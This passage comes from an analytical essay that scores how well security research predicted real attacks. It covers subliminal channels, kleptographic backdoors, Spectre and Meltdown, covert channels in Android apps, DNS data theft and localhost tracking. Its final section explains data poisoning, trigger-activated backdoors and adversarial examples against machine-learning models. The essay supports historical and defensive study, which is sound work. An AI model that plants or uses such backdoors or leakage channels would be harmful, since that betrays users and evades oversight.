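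Differential power analysis gets the third grade, with a lead time of zero, because its discoverers published it after they had broken real products. Simple power analysis may deserve the top grade, but the evidence that pay-television hackers used it is thin. If they did, academic researchers were several years late. The patents make this harder to score because they are public documents. If they count as the first description, the lead time before hostile use was perhaps a few years, but if only research papers count, researchers missed the attack.

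The method still worked on new products long after the banks had dealt with it. In 2016 researchers used an improved version to recover the key that protected software updates for Philips Hue lamps. Millions of lamps shared that key, and the lamps' wireless protocol had bugs, so the researchers were able to demonstrate a worm that could spread from lamp to lamp. They calculated that a city like Paris had enough lamps for the worm to keep spreading.

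### Hiding a message in a signature

The history of deliberate leaks in cryptography began with nuclear arms control. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count American Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them. Each message would carry a digital signature, a number that proves who produced the message. The Soviets had to be able to check these signatures without the Americans being able to forge them.

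Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that the signatures could carry hidden information. Under the plan, the Soviets would build the cryptographic part of the equipment, so they could make each signature reveal its silo's location. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story and adds that the US National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent. The Americans eventually dropped the plan because of its cost. Some details are doubtful, since the account relies on a chapter Simmons wrote some twenty years later. One reader also questioned whether the missiles were Minutemen.

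In 1983, Simmons published a problem about two prisoners who may write to each other only if the warden can read everything. To communicate secretly, they need a channel hidden within the messages the warden reads, which Simmons called a subliminal channel. In the simplest version, every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text, and the sender's choice between them carries one secret bit.

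Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, admits that the first examples were hard to turn into anything practical. New signature schemes solved that problem within a year. In the one invented by Taher ElGamal, a prime *p* and a number *w* are public, and the signer has a secret key *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *wʳ* mod *p*, and finds *y* such that

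*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and *r* stays secret. Simmons replaced *r* with the hidden message. A receiver who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r*, while everyone else sees a valid signature.

In a toy example with *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, the open message is 11 and the hidden one is 3. Then *x* = 5³ mod 23 = 10, and *y* = 17 works because 7 × 10 + 3 × 17 = 121, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 22. The receiver solves the same equation for *r* and gets 3. An honest signer who happened to pick 3 at random would have produced exactly the same signature, so an inspector cannot tell from the signature that it hides a message. The main drawback is that the receiver needs the signing key and could therefore forge signatures.

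The hidden message can be as long as the open one. Another scheme that Simmons used looked even more practical, but John Pollard broke it within a week of the conference talk. ElGamal's scheme lasted, and the US government based its Digital Signature Algorithm on it. Simmons was therefore not surprised that the new standard had the same weakness (*Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, 1993).

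Subliminal channels get the second grade, a laboratory demonstration. The lead time from the 1983 paper to a practical construction was about a year. Anyone can check that the channels work by doing the arithmetic.

### Backdoors that only one person can use

The sender in a subliminal channel normally wants to leak information. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a manufacturer could make customers' devices leak keys without their knowledge, and called the subject kleptography.

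A manufacturer can easily build a crude backdoor, for example by making the device's random numbers predictable, but anyone who takes the device apart can then find the backdoor and use it too. Yung and Young's *Kleptography* describes a better one that contains the attacker's public key. The device uses that key to encrypt the stolen secret before hiding it in its output. Someone who takes the device apart will find the backdoor, but can't read the secrets it has already leaked without the attacker's private key.

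Young and Yung's first RSA version hides the secret in the customer's public key. The device encrypts the value from which it derived the prime *p*, then picks *q* so that the encrypted value appears in the first half of *n* = *pq*. The customer publishes *n* as usual. The attacker copies the first half, decrypts it, recovers *p*, and divides *n* by *p* to get *q*. Young and Yung had built a working version by 1996, so the lead time to demonstration was again zero. The attacker's key was only half as long as the customer's and so easier to break, a weakness that later versions fixed.

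Some critics dismissed this as theory because attackers had many easier options. The objection was fair, and spies seldom needed covert channels for a similar reason. Yung and Young mention that people had recently found cruder tampering in real systems. But a government that wants to read other people's messages without exposing its own citizens to other spies has good reason to prefer a backdoor that only it can use.

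The suspected real case is Dual EC, a random number generator for cryptography. It keeps an internal state, which it updates after each output. Its specification includes two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knows the secret number linking them can calculate the next state from the current output. They could then predict later outputs and any encryption keys that a program makes from them.

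Yung and Young had described the same structure for Diffie–Hellman. A device with a secret number *a* sends out *gᵃ*. The tampered device derives its next secret from *Yᵃ*, where *Y* = *gᵏ* is the attacker's public key and *k* is the private key. The attacker intercepts *gᵃ* and raises it to the power *k*. Since (*gᵃ*)*ᵏ* = (*gᵏ*)*ᵃ*, the result is *Yᵃ*, from which the attacker can derive the device's next secret. The attacker can repeat this for as long as the device keeps running.

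The mathematics shows that Dual EC can contain a backdoor. Yung and Young add that researchers had confirmed the recovery with randomly generated points. But people who generate their own points can keep the number linking them, so this experiment can't show that whoever chose the official points kept theirs, or that anyone used it to read real traffic. Those claims concern what people knew and intended, and they need other evidence. Yung and Young call the backdoor "alleged", whereas *Cliptography* (Yung, Russell and colleagues, 2015) refers to "Backdoored Dual EC" without qualification. This difference in wording is weak evidence, especially as Yung contributed to both and had helped to invent the theory.

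Kleptography therefore gets at least the second grade. It would get the top grade if somebody planted and used a backdoor in Dual EC. The lead time would then be at most 19 years, from the 1996 paper to the 2015 presentation. Even then, Young and Yung might deserve only partial credit for foresight, because a designer could have learned the idea from their work. They noted in their first paper that certain organisations would love the idea, and the designer could have worked at one of those organisations.

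## Processor side channels before and after Spectre and Meltdown

An attacker has to get hold of a smartcard or its terminal to measure the card's power use. An attacker who can run a program on the victim's computer needs no equipment, because the two programs share a processor and each affects how fast the other runs. Researchers took more than twenty years to find out how much an attacker could learn from these timing effects. In January 2018 they announced Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors already in billions of devices.

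### Why discarded work leaves a trace

Processors are much faster than main memory, so they keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) describes Intel chips on which a read from main memory takes about 200 clock cycles and a read from the fastest cache takes about 5. A program that times its own reads can therefore tell which data was already in the cache.

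This is enough to spy on another program. Suppose the attacker's program and the victim's use the same code library. The attacker removes one piece of the library from the cache, waits a moment, and then times a read of that piece. If the read is fast, the victim must have used the piece in the meantime.

Caches don't remove all the waiting, so processors also work ahead. Programs contain many branches, where the next step depends on a condition. If the data needed to check the condition hasn't arrived yet, the processor predicts the outcome from that branch's past outcomes, saves a checkpoint and continues along the predicted path. This is called speculative execution. It saves time when the prediction is correct, but if the prediction is wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the results.

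When a processor discards work it did on a wrong prediction, it does not restore the cache. Anything loaded during that work stays in the cache, so later reads of it are faster. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that wrong predictions were harmless to security because the program never received the discarded results.

Spectre uses the leftover data to read secrets. Suppose a program has a table of 100 public entries and checks that a requested entry number is within the table before looking it up. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass, and then requests an entry beyond the end of the table, where a secret is stored. While the check is still waiting for data, the processor reads the secret. In a vulnerable program, the next step uses the secret to pick an entry from a second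 table. If the secret is 83, entry 83 goes into the cache. The check then fails and the processor discards the results, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry in the second table, learns the secret from the fast read of entry 83, and can repeat the process for the next secret.

In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program tries to read kernel memory. Vulnerable chips block the read only after later instructions have used the forbidden data and left a trace of it in the cache. A processor that never passes forbidden data to later instructions is immune to Meltdown but can still be open to Spectre, because the victim program in a Spectre attack reads only memory that it is allowed to read.

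### What the 1995 paper warned about

Within days of the announcement, people pointed out that someone had foreseen the problem. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) mentioned a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of loading information into the cache across privilege boundaries. Dave B's *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!* (2018), a post to a mailing list for FreeBSD operating system users, gave a title and a date of 1995.

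That paper was *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995), a security review of Intel's processors under a US National Security Agency programme for evaluating trusted products. The line people had in mind is the sixth item in a list of security flaws, which Dave B quotes as "Prefetching may fetch otherwise inaccessible instructions in Virtual 8086 mode." Prefetching means loading something before the program requests it, and Virtual 8086 mode lets newer processors run programs written for a much older chip. The observation came from a 1992 paper.

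This doesn't predict Meltdown. The line names a target and a condition, but it gives only half of a mechanism, because it doesn't explain how a program could find out what forbidden thing the processor had fetched. It is also about instructions, whereas Meltdown reads data. Hackaday adds that the Pentium Pro, Intel's first processor of this family with speculative execution, came out in 1995, so a flaw noted in 1992 must have been in an earlier and simpler design.

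The paper has a better claim to anticipating Meltdown than that one line suggests, because it also warned of a covert timing channel through the cache. It therefore contained rough versions of both halves of the attack, a processor that fetches data it shouldn't and a cache that can carry a message. Seeing that the processor's own discarded work could send that message was still a considerable leap, though the connection looks easy in hindsight.

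*Re: trusting the processor chip*, a 1996 message to the cypherpunks mailing list, describes from memory what is probably this paper as a catalogue of processor bugs, including byte sequences that stopped the chip. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers before 2018 did not see the paper as a warning about leaks.

Sibert and colleagues' most far-sighted argument was a more general one, that hardware protection received much less scrutiny than software and that this was getting harder to justify as hardware became more complex. Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, explains the delay in finding such flaws in nearly the same way, saying that the people with the skills to find them were busy with ordinary software bugs. The argument is too broad to score as a prediction, but a chip maker who had acted on it in 1995 would have been looking for flaws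 in hardware, where Spectre and Meltdown were later found.

### Stealing keys through shared hardware

In 1998 researchers warned that ciphers that use large lookup tables might leak their keys through the cache. By 2005 laboratory experiments had confirmed this for many versions of AES, the standard cipher that replaced DES. That year Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* showed that caches could leak RSA keys too, and much faster than anyone would have expected from the covert channels of the 1970s.

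Percival began with almost the same page-reading trick that Mullen had demonstrated on Multics, then moved it from the disk to the processor's fastest cache. Intel's Pentium 4 had a feature called Hyper-Threading, which let two programs run at once on one processor core and share that cache. The receiver fills the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long it takes to reread. Whenever the sender reads something, it pushes out part of the receiver's data, which then takes longer to read.

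On a 2.8 GHz chip, this channel carried about 400 kilobytes per second. That is 3.2 million bits per second, or 32,000 times the rate classed as high in the Orange Book. The channel could transmit a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The same receiver can also spy on a program that isn't trying to send anything. Percival ran it alongside OpenSSL during an RSA calculation. The squarings and multiplications used different areas of working memory, so they left different footprints in the cache. Each multiplication revealed a 1 in a secret exponent, and a long run of squarings revealed 0s. This gave about 200 of the 512 bits in each of OpenSSL's two exponents. Closer study of the footprints gave about 110 more.

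An attacker who has 310 bits of each exponent, slightly more than 60%, can easily find the rest. Brumley and Boneh had needed 1.4 million decryptions to get a key from a web server, whereas Percival's spy program could get a key by observing a single decryption. The conditions were favourable, since he started the spy program first and kept other programs to a minimum, and he acknowledged that a real attacker might need several attempts. The attacker also needed to be already running a program on the same machine.

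Percival suggested that chip designers could stop one program from pushing out more than its fair share of another's data, though he admitted that he didn't know enough about chip design to tell whether this was practical. He also suggested that operating systems could stop programs with different privileges from sharing a core, and that programmers could write code whose steps and memory accesses never depend on the key, an approach now called constant-time programming. This might slow RSA by as little as 10%, but it would mean rewriting a great deal of software, and OpenSSL's arithmetic code alone contained more than a thousand "if" statements. eWeek reported that Intel was working on patches with operating-system makers such as Microsoft and Red Hat, and that an Intel security architect thought cryptography companies could help by changing their software.

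Researchers next targeted the branch predictor, publishing an attack called branch prediction analysis in 2007. The predictor records which way recent branches went, and programs on the same core share that record. If a cryptographic program takes one path for a 1 in the key and another for a 0, a spy program can learn which path it took from the effect on predictions for the spy's own branches. Later tests found that x86 processors had no documented instruction for clearing the predictor, so the leak remained even with every available defence switched on.

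By 2007, researchers had stolen keys through both components that Spectre would later combine. But these earlier attacks could only reveal what a victim's program actually did. Constant-time code protected well against them because its branches and memory accesses don't depend on the key. It protects much less well against Spectre, which makes the processor execute instructions that the program would not run in normal operation.

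### Near misses in 2017

In July 2017 Anders Fogh published an experiment that came within one step of Meltdown. It tested whether an ordinary program could read the kernel's memory. The processor would block the read, but Fogh suspected it might run a few more instructions first. His program therefore kept the processor busy to delay the block, tried to read a value from the kernel's memory, and used that value in the next instruction to choose which location to load into the cache.

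Fogh first checked whether the discarded instruction left any trace. Over about 1,000 runs, reading the location afterwards took an average of 71 ticks if the discarded instruction had touched it and 286 if it hadn't. The variation within each group was far too small to explain the difference. He then arranged for the kernel value to be 4,096, which should have moved the trace. It didn't move, so Fogh concluded that the chip replaced forbidden values with zero.

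He called this a negative result, but wrote that he seemed to have opened a Pandora's box, because his tests had shown that discarded instructions leave a measurable trace and that the processor continues speculative execution after violating the isolation between kernel and user memory.

Fogh's post is a far better public warning than the line from 1995. It specifies the mechanism, the target and the condition, and gets only the last step wrong. But it gave defenders no extra time, because Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June, eight weeks before the post (Horn, 2018, *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel*). Several teams discovered the problem independently within months of each other, after more than twenty years in which nobody had published it. This suggests that the earlier work on caches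 had finally made the discovery feasible, although people who found it sooner and kept quiet would not appear in this history.

A defence against Meltdown was public before the attack. On 4 May 2017, a group at Graz University of Technology proposed a change to Linux called KAISER, in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64* (Gruss, 2017). The group wanted to stop a less serious leak. Operating systems place the kernel at a random address so that attackers can't find it, and several attacks had recently revealed the address. KAISER hides it by removing nearly all of the kernel from the memory map that ordinary programs run with, which also leaves Meltdown with almost nothing to read.

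The organisers of Black Hat, a large security conference, turned down a talk on KAISER that summer. Half a year later, KAISER was the standard protection against Meltdown, though Kocher and colleagues note that it does not protect against Spectre. The Graz group had predicted the wrong attack, or at least a much milder one, so a count of correct predictions would not include their work as a success, even though anyone who took their advice would have been better prepared for Meltdown.

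### The cost of the 2018 disclosures

The companies had planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the announcement came six days early, after news sites noticed unusual changes to Linux and before some systems had patches. Kocher and colleagues had made Spectre work on Intel and AMD chips and on phone processors based on Arm's design. They had also written a JavaScript version that read data from the browser running it. This mattered because browsers routinely run JavaScript written by strangers.

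*Side Channels* counted the two attacks as a multibillion-dollar incident, alongside Tempest and differential power analysis, and expected them to force a redesign of all high-performance processors between 2020 and 2025. The total cost is hard to check. The slowdowns caused by the patches are better documented, but they varied a lot. Estimates for the Meltdown patches ranged from 5% to 30% on certain specialised tasks, while companies reported little effect in general use. Tests of the Spectre patches on recent Intel chips showed slowdowns of 2% to 14%. Some patched computers also restarted without warning.

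By October 2018, Intel had reportedly built protections against Meltdown and one form of Spectre into its newest chips. Software still had to handle the form of Spectre that bypasses a program's own checks.

Intel (2018) maintained that the attacks did not mean its processors were working outside their specification. This is basically right, and it explains why the flaw survived so much testing. A processor's specification covers the results of each instruction but leaves the contents of the cache and the time taken to the chip's designers. *Transient-Execution Attacks* describes the problem as an imperfect abstraction, because hardware interfaces have to hide details to be manageable and software could observe some of them. The proof about seL4 failed for the same reason.

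In early 2018 Schneier told readers to expect more vulnerabilities along these lines. He was right, but his prediction would have been very hard to disprove because it gave no mechanism or deadline. The results of a more systematic search that November are easier to score. Researchers tested eight kinds of forbidden processor operation, besides reading the kernel's memory, for leaks like Meltdown. Two of them leaked, which is a precision of 25%. That is not bad for a search of this kind, since each test took little effort and nobody had to build a defence against the six that didn't leak. The researchers also found five new ways to mistrain the branch predictor.

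Spectre and Meltdown can only read data, but some other hardware attacks can change it. Kocher and colleagues mention earlier work in which ordinary software altered the contents of physical memory. The best-known attack of this type is Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows.

### The search for hostile use

Dell said on 26 January 2018 that nobody had reported a real-world attack using either flaw, although researchers had working demonstrations. Samples of test code that used the flaws turned up that year. In 2021 somebody uploaded a working exploit to a public malware-scanning service, but it came from a commercial toolkit for security testers. Neither the samples nor the exploit is reliable evidence that attackers used the flaws.

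The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened, because Meltdown leaves no trace in a computer's ordinary logs. But criminals would probably rarely bother with such attacks, since they would first need to get a program onto the victim's machine, and anyone who can do that can often steal data more simply. The most attractive targets were web browsers and cloud computers shared by many customers. Their developers and operators were among the first to hear of the flaws and had strong reasons to patch them.

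Spectre and Meltdown therefore get the third grade, for forcing a defence. They don't count as missed attacks, even though the flaw went unnoticed in public for more than twenty years, because a missed attack needs a known attacker and, as far as the public record shows, researchers found the flaw first. The defence was very expensive for an attack with no confirmed victims, but it would have been reckless to leave billions of processors open to attack after working methods had been published.

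### Looking for the next leak in old papers

After 2018, some researchers tried to find leaks in processor designs before manufacturers built them. Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues (2021), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, reasoned that chip designers seeking more speed would turn to ideas already published. They searched the research literature on processor design and identified seven kinds of optimisation that could leak data in new ways.

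One of the simplest is the silent store. If a program writes a value that is already in that memory location, the processor can skip the write. This saves a little time, so an attacker who measures the timing can learn that the two values were equal. An attacker who can also choose one of the values can test guesses about the other. The team built silent stores into a simulated processor, found a way to magnify the timing difference, and used it to break constant-time cryptography.

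Their most alarming example was a new type of prefetcher, called a data memory-dependent prefetcher. Ordinary prefetchers detect patterns in the locations a program reads, so if it reads every tenth entry of a table, they load the next few of those entries in advance. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also uses the contents of memory. If a program keeps using numbers from one table as positions in another, the prefetcher reads ahead in the first table and loads whatever those numbers point to.

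Suppose an attacker runs a program in a sandbox and stores a chosen number just past the end of the program's table. The prefetcher reads past the end, treats the number as a position and fetches the private data stored there. It then treats that data as another position and loads from there, which leaves a trace in the cache. By changing the number, the attacker could read all the memory outside the sandbox. Defences designed for Spectre would not stop this, because the processor does not mispredict a branch.

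These predictions are unusually good because each specifies a mechanism, a target and the condition that somebody builds the optimisation. The team also gave reasons to expect that somebody would. Intel had recently patented one such prefetcher, and outside tests suggested that some Intel chips already had a limited form of silent store. The patent is fairly weak evidence, since companies patent many things they never make. For two of the other optimisations, limited versions were already on the market and researchers had attacked them, so there the paper extended a known attack.

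The simulated attack puts silent stores in the second grade. The paper's predictions as a whole are harder to score because they are conditional. If no manufacturer builds one of the seven optimisations, the warning about it is untested and should not count as a false alarm. Otherwise the paper would be marked down whenever a chip designer read it and decided to leave an optimisation out.

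## Which hidden channels attackers have been caught using

Spectre has no confirmed victims, but companies and criminals have used simpler hidden channels on a large scale. The best count comes from Android, which keeps each app in its own sandbox and requires permission to read data such as the phone's location or identifying number. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, looked for apps that got such data without permission.

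### Android apps that bypassed permissions

The team downloaded 88,113 popular apps and ran each one for ten minutes on a real phone, while a program tapped the screen at random and other software recorded what the app sent over the internet. They searched for protected data leaving the phone rather than for the channels themselves. If an app sent data it had no permission to read, they took an example apart to find out how it had obtained the data, then searched all the other apps for the same code.

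The researchers caught 61 apps, about 1 in 1,400 of those they tested. Of these, 42 were built with Unity, a game engine whose code read a fixed hardware address through an unguarded request to the operating system. Another 13 used a covert channel in software from one of two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads. When an app with permission to read the phone's identifying number contained this software, the software saved a copy of the number in a file on the memory card, and other apps with the same company's software read it. Five more apps obtained the address of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal where the phone is. The last was a photo app that sent its maker the locations stored in users' pictures, perhaps innocently.

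More than 12,000 apps, or about 14% of the sample, contained code that could exploit one of these channels. Only about 0.5% of them were caught doing so, and *Side Channels* cites these numbers in concluding that such leaks are "not yet" a big deal. That reading is too generous, because most of the 12,000 had permission to read the data anyway. Apps that lacked permission used the channels much more often:

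| Source of the code | Apps containing it | Of these, apps without permission | Caught using the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 12,408 | 748 | 42 (6%) |
| Baidu | 153 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Salmonads | 6 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Together, these make up 55 of 773 apps, or 7%. The true share is probably higher, since random tapping rarely gets past a login screen and some apps disguised or protected their traffic. This share also doesn't measure how many people the apps reach. The 20 Baidu apps without permission had at least 700 million installations, although the channel worked only on phones where another app had already written the file.

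Covert channels between phone apps therefore get the top grade, "use in the wild". In 2012, researchers suggested shared storage as a channel between Android apps. The key that Baidu used to encrypt its file contains what looks like a date, 3 December 2012. If it is a date, Baidu may have built its channel that same year, leaving defenders almost no time to act on the warning.

### Card numbers hidden in address lookups

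The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. To look up a name, a computer sends a request that eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. A thief who owns a domain can therefore receive stolen data in the names that an infected computer looks up.

G DATA's *New FrameworkPOS variant exfiltrates data via DNS requests* (2014) describes malware that stole card numbers from shop tills and sent them out in DNS requests, a method it calls "rather uncommon". Thieves had already used a variant of FrameworkPOS against Sally Beauty, an American shop chain, early that year. Blake Curlovic, a former employee who had helped to investigate, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the intruders copied the malware to roughly 6,000 tills.

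According to a comment posted under Curlovic's name, the thieves needed DNS because the company's firewall blocked the tills from making outside connections, except to card processors, but let DNS requests through. The investigators saw the requests but concluded that the malware was broken and no data was leaving. About 260,000 stolen cards went on sale, though the company acknowledged only 25,000. A 16-digit number holds about 53 bits, so all 260,000 would fit in less than two megabytes, which is small enough to send over a slow channel.

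Other criminals used DNS. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) lists Multigrain and two other programs that attacked shop tills, and Anomali (2016) described another FrameworkPOS infection that used a DNS covert channel. Denis, a program discovered in 2017, used DNS to receive commands as well as send data.

The biggest reported case is doubtful and shouldn't count without better evidence. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) attributes the theft of 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot to the malware FrameworkPOS, and treats the numbers as having been sent out through DNS requests. But the security company G DATA presented DNS requests as the main difference between the new variant it described and the malware already known, and it did not report that Home Depot's card numbers were sent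 out that way.

DNS smuggling resembles the leak through the customer's bill on Lampson's 1973 list, because both hide data in messages the system has to let out anyway. But the resemblance is too loose to credit Lampson with predicting DNS smuggling.

### Tracking through local connections

A phone can open a network connection to itself, using an address called localhost. App developers use such connections for testing, and some apps use them for logging in. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) showed that Meta and the Russian internet company Yandex had used these connections to link people's web browsing to their identities.

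Meta and Yandex both supply scripts that millions of websites use for advertising or to measure their traffic. When somebody opened such a site in an Android browser, Meta's script sent the browser's identifying cookie to the Facebook or Instagram app on the same phone. The app forwarded it to Meta, which could match it to the person's account. Yandex's script instead fetched the phone's advertising identifier from a Yandex app and sent it to Yandex. Clearing cookies, browsing in private mode or using a VPN did not prevent this tracking.

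In April 2025 the team used a browser in the United States, imitating an Android phone, to visit 100,000 popular websites. Meta's script tried to connect to the phone on about 17,000 of them and Yandex's on about 1,300. Yandex had been doing this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Both stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers went public. In May 2026 a US judge let most of the privacy claims in a class action against Meta proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta privacy claims over Android tracking allegations to proceed* (2026).

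Yandex's tracking went unnoticed for eight years partly because it was hard to trigger in a test. Its apps waited about three days before accepting connections, while researchers usually test an app for minutes or hours. A tester also had to combine the right app with the right website. Reardon and colleagues ran apps one at a time, so their study would almost certainly have missed this channel, which was already two years old when they published.

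The local connections are best classified as a missed attack. Nobody had described web pages and apps working together to track people, and several browser engineers told Vlummens and colleagues that their threat models had not explicitly considered it. Researchers had already proposed local connections as a covert channel between apps, and others had found that about 15% of popular apps, including some from Yandex, accepted network connections. The tracking broke the separation that browsers and phones were supposed to keep between web browsing and other apps, even if localhost isn't strictly a covert channel because it is designed for communication.

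### Signals across air gaps

Researchers have published many ways for malware on an air-gapped computer (one with no outside network connection) to signal to a nearby device using heat, light or sound. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker stealing data this way.

Experiments have confirmed the physical effects. In 2006 Steven Murdoch showed that a computer's clock drifts slightly with temperature, so anyone who can get accurate timestamps from the computer can estimate how hard its processor is working. Other researchers found that the status lights on 11 of 12 modems flickered in step with the data passing through them, fast enough for someone with a telescope to read the data.

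Spies have also exploited accidental leaks of this kind. In 2002 Markus Kuhn showed how to read a computer screen from its glow on the user's face or shirt. According to Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency used this technique against foreign embassies under the code name Ocean. That was a side channel, however, and it didn't require malware on the embassies' computers.

Malware that signals on purpose is harder to use. The attacker has to get the program onto an isolated machine and place a receiver within range. Someone who can arrange both can probably also get a person or a storage device to carry the data out. Air-gap signalling therefore gets the second grade, a laboratory demonstration. With the end of 2026 as the deadline, it is provisionally a false alarm. The evidence for this is weak, because organisations that isolate their computers tend to be secretive about breaches.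 The Android study adds no evidence, since it excluded signals between two devices.

### How often attackers exploit ordinary flaws

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws recorded in ordinary software. The security firm VulnCheck put the share at about 1.4% for flaws recorded in 2026, the news site Clubic reported that November. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 (0.9%) of the 418,263 flaws in a database covering many years. By contrast, Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, cite earlier research that put the share at about 35%.

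Such percentages depend heavily on how many flaws people find and record. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US firms with early access to an AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4% (the match with VulnCheck's figure is a coincidence), because the firms disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not change.

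Estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw vary even more. Among 2,389 flaws whose first recorded exploitation came after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median delay of 298 days. An earlier study of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and exploited in the wild reported an average of five days. Much of the difference may arise because most of the dates behind the longer figure record when a catalogue listed a flaw, which can be years after the first attack. CISA, for example, listed 287 flaws on the day it opened its catalogue in 2021. Another group of researchers identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

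None of these rates can be applied to a whole class of attack, such as timing attacks or DNS smuggling. A recorded flaw is usually one mistake in one product, whereas a class of attack may work against thousands of products. Suppose a class covers 100 flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one of them is

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%.

Even this figure isn't reliable, because the chances are not independent. Attackers can reuse a technique from one product on the next, and a single obstacle, such as having to be in the same building, may protect every product. Catalogues of exploited flaws also leave out many leaks. CISA probably wouldn't count Baidu's shared file or Meta's local connections, because its test requires code to have run without permission and people had installed these apps themselves.

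### The cheapest route that works

The usual explanation for the low rates is economic. Katz and Livshits argue that whether an attack is used on a mass scale depends on how easy it is and whether it reliably makes money. An attacker with a simple method has no reason to use a sophisticated one.

A hidden channel that nobody bothers to use today may become attractive once defenders close the easier routes. In the Sally Beauty theft, the intruders logged in remotely as a district manager, whose laptop had the username and password taped to the front. They then found an administrator's password in a script on the company's network. They needed a hidden channel only to get the card numbers out past the firewall. In May 2025, the developers of Google's Chrome browser announced that they would disable the technique Meta's script was using, and a few weeks later the script switched to another.

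The explanation is testable only if someone estimates beforehand how difficult each route is, because after any attack one can claim that the attacker chose the easiest. It also doesn't explain why a particular attack is absent. Katz and Livshits point out that an attack may have disappeared because it is no longer profitable, in which case the defence against it is a waste, or because the defence is working. They suggest running some defences only part of the time and restoring them fully if attacks return. In a simulation based on nine years of rules for detecting network attacks, this cut false alarms by about 20% but missed some real attacks.

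Cost is a poorer guide to what intelligence services will do, because a single success can be worth a great deal to them. They do economise to some extent, as when the United States used radio eavesdropping only for targets that its malware couldn't reach. But they can afford methods that would be unprofitable for a thief, and they have strong reasons to hide their successes. In 1976 the KGB began hiding magnetic bugs in IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. A rumour once held that spies could tell what someone was typing on a Selectric from the sound, but these bugs were magnetic. The Americans found sixteen of them in 1984, so for eight years any count of known attacks on those typewriters would have been zero.

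## Attacks on machine learning: early forecasts and later events

Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but a machine-learning model learns its rules from examples. A spam filter, for instance, might learn from thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. This gives attackers two new options, which are to tamper with the examples or to look for inputs that the trained model gets wrong.

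Many researchers took up both ideas. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on machine learning security in six years. In a survey from about the same time, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. If the papers were good forecasts, attacks on those organisations should soon have followed.

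### What researchers expected

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the possible attacks on machine learning into eight kinds in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* The kinds differ in whether the attacker influences the training or only probes the finished model, whether the attacker wants one particular mistake or as many as possible, and whether the attack gets something harmful past the system or makes the system unusable. Nearly any attack on a model fits one of the eight, so the classification is hard to score as a forecast. Later papers described how such attacks could work.

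In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the training examples or their labels to make the model less accurate. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed in 2012 how to calculate especially damaging examples to add. A backdoor is a more selective version, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a small sticker in a photograph. For both attacks, the attacker usually needs to be able to alter part of the training data. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to give the trained model an input containing the trigger.

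An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has changed very slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the academic study of adversarial examples against neural networks to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2013. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *y* its correct label, the attacker looks for a new input *x′* such that

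‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*,

where ε is the largest change allowed.

A simplified example shows how tiny changes to a picture can change the label a program gives it. Suppose a program multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. One picture scores 1.5, and the weights have an average size of 0.02. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by 1% of the brightness range, which nobody would notice in a single pixel. Every change lowers the total slightly, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, to −0.5, so the program no longer labels the picture "cat".

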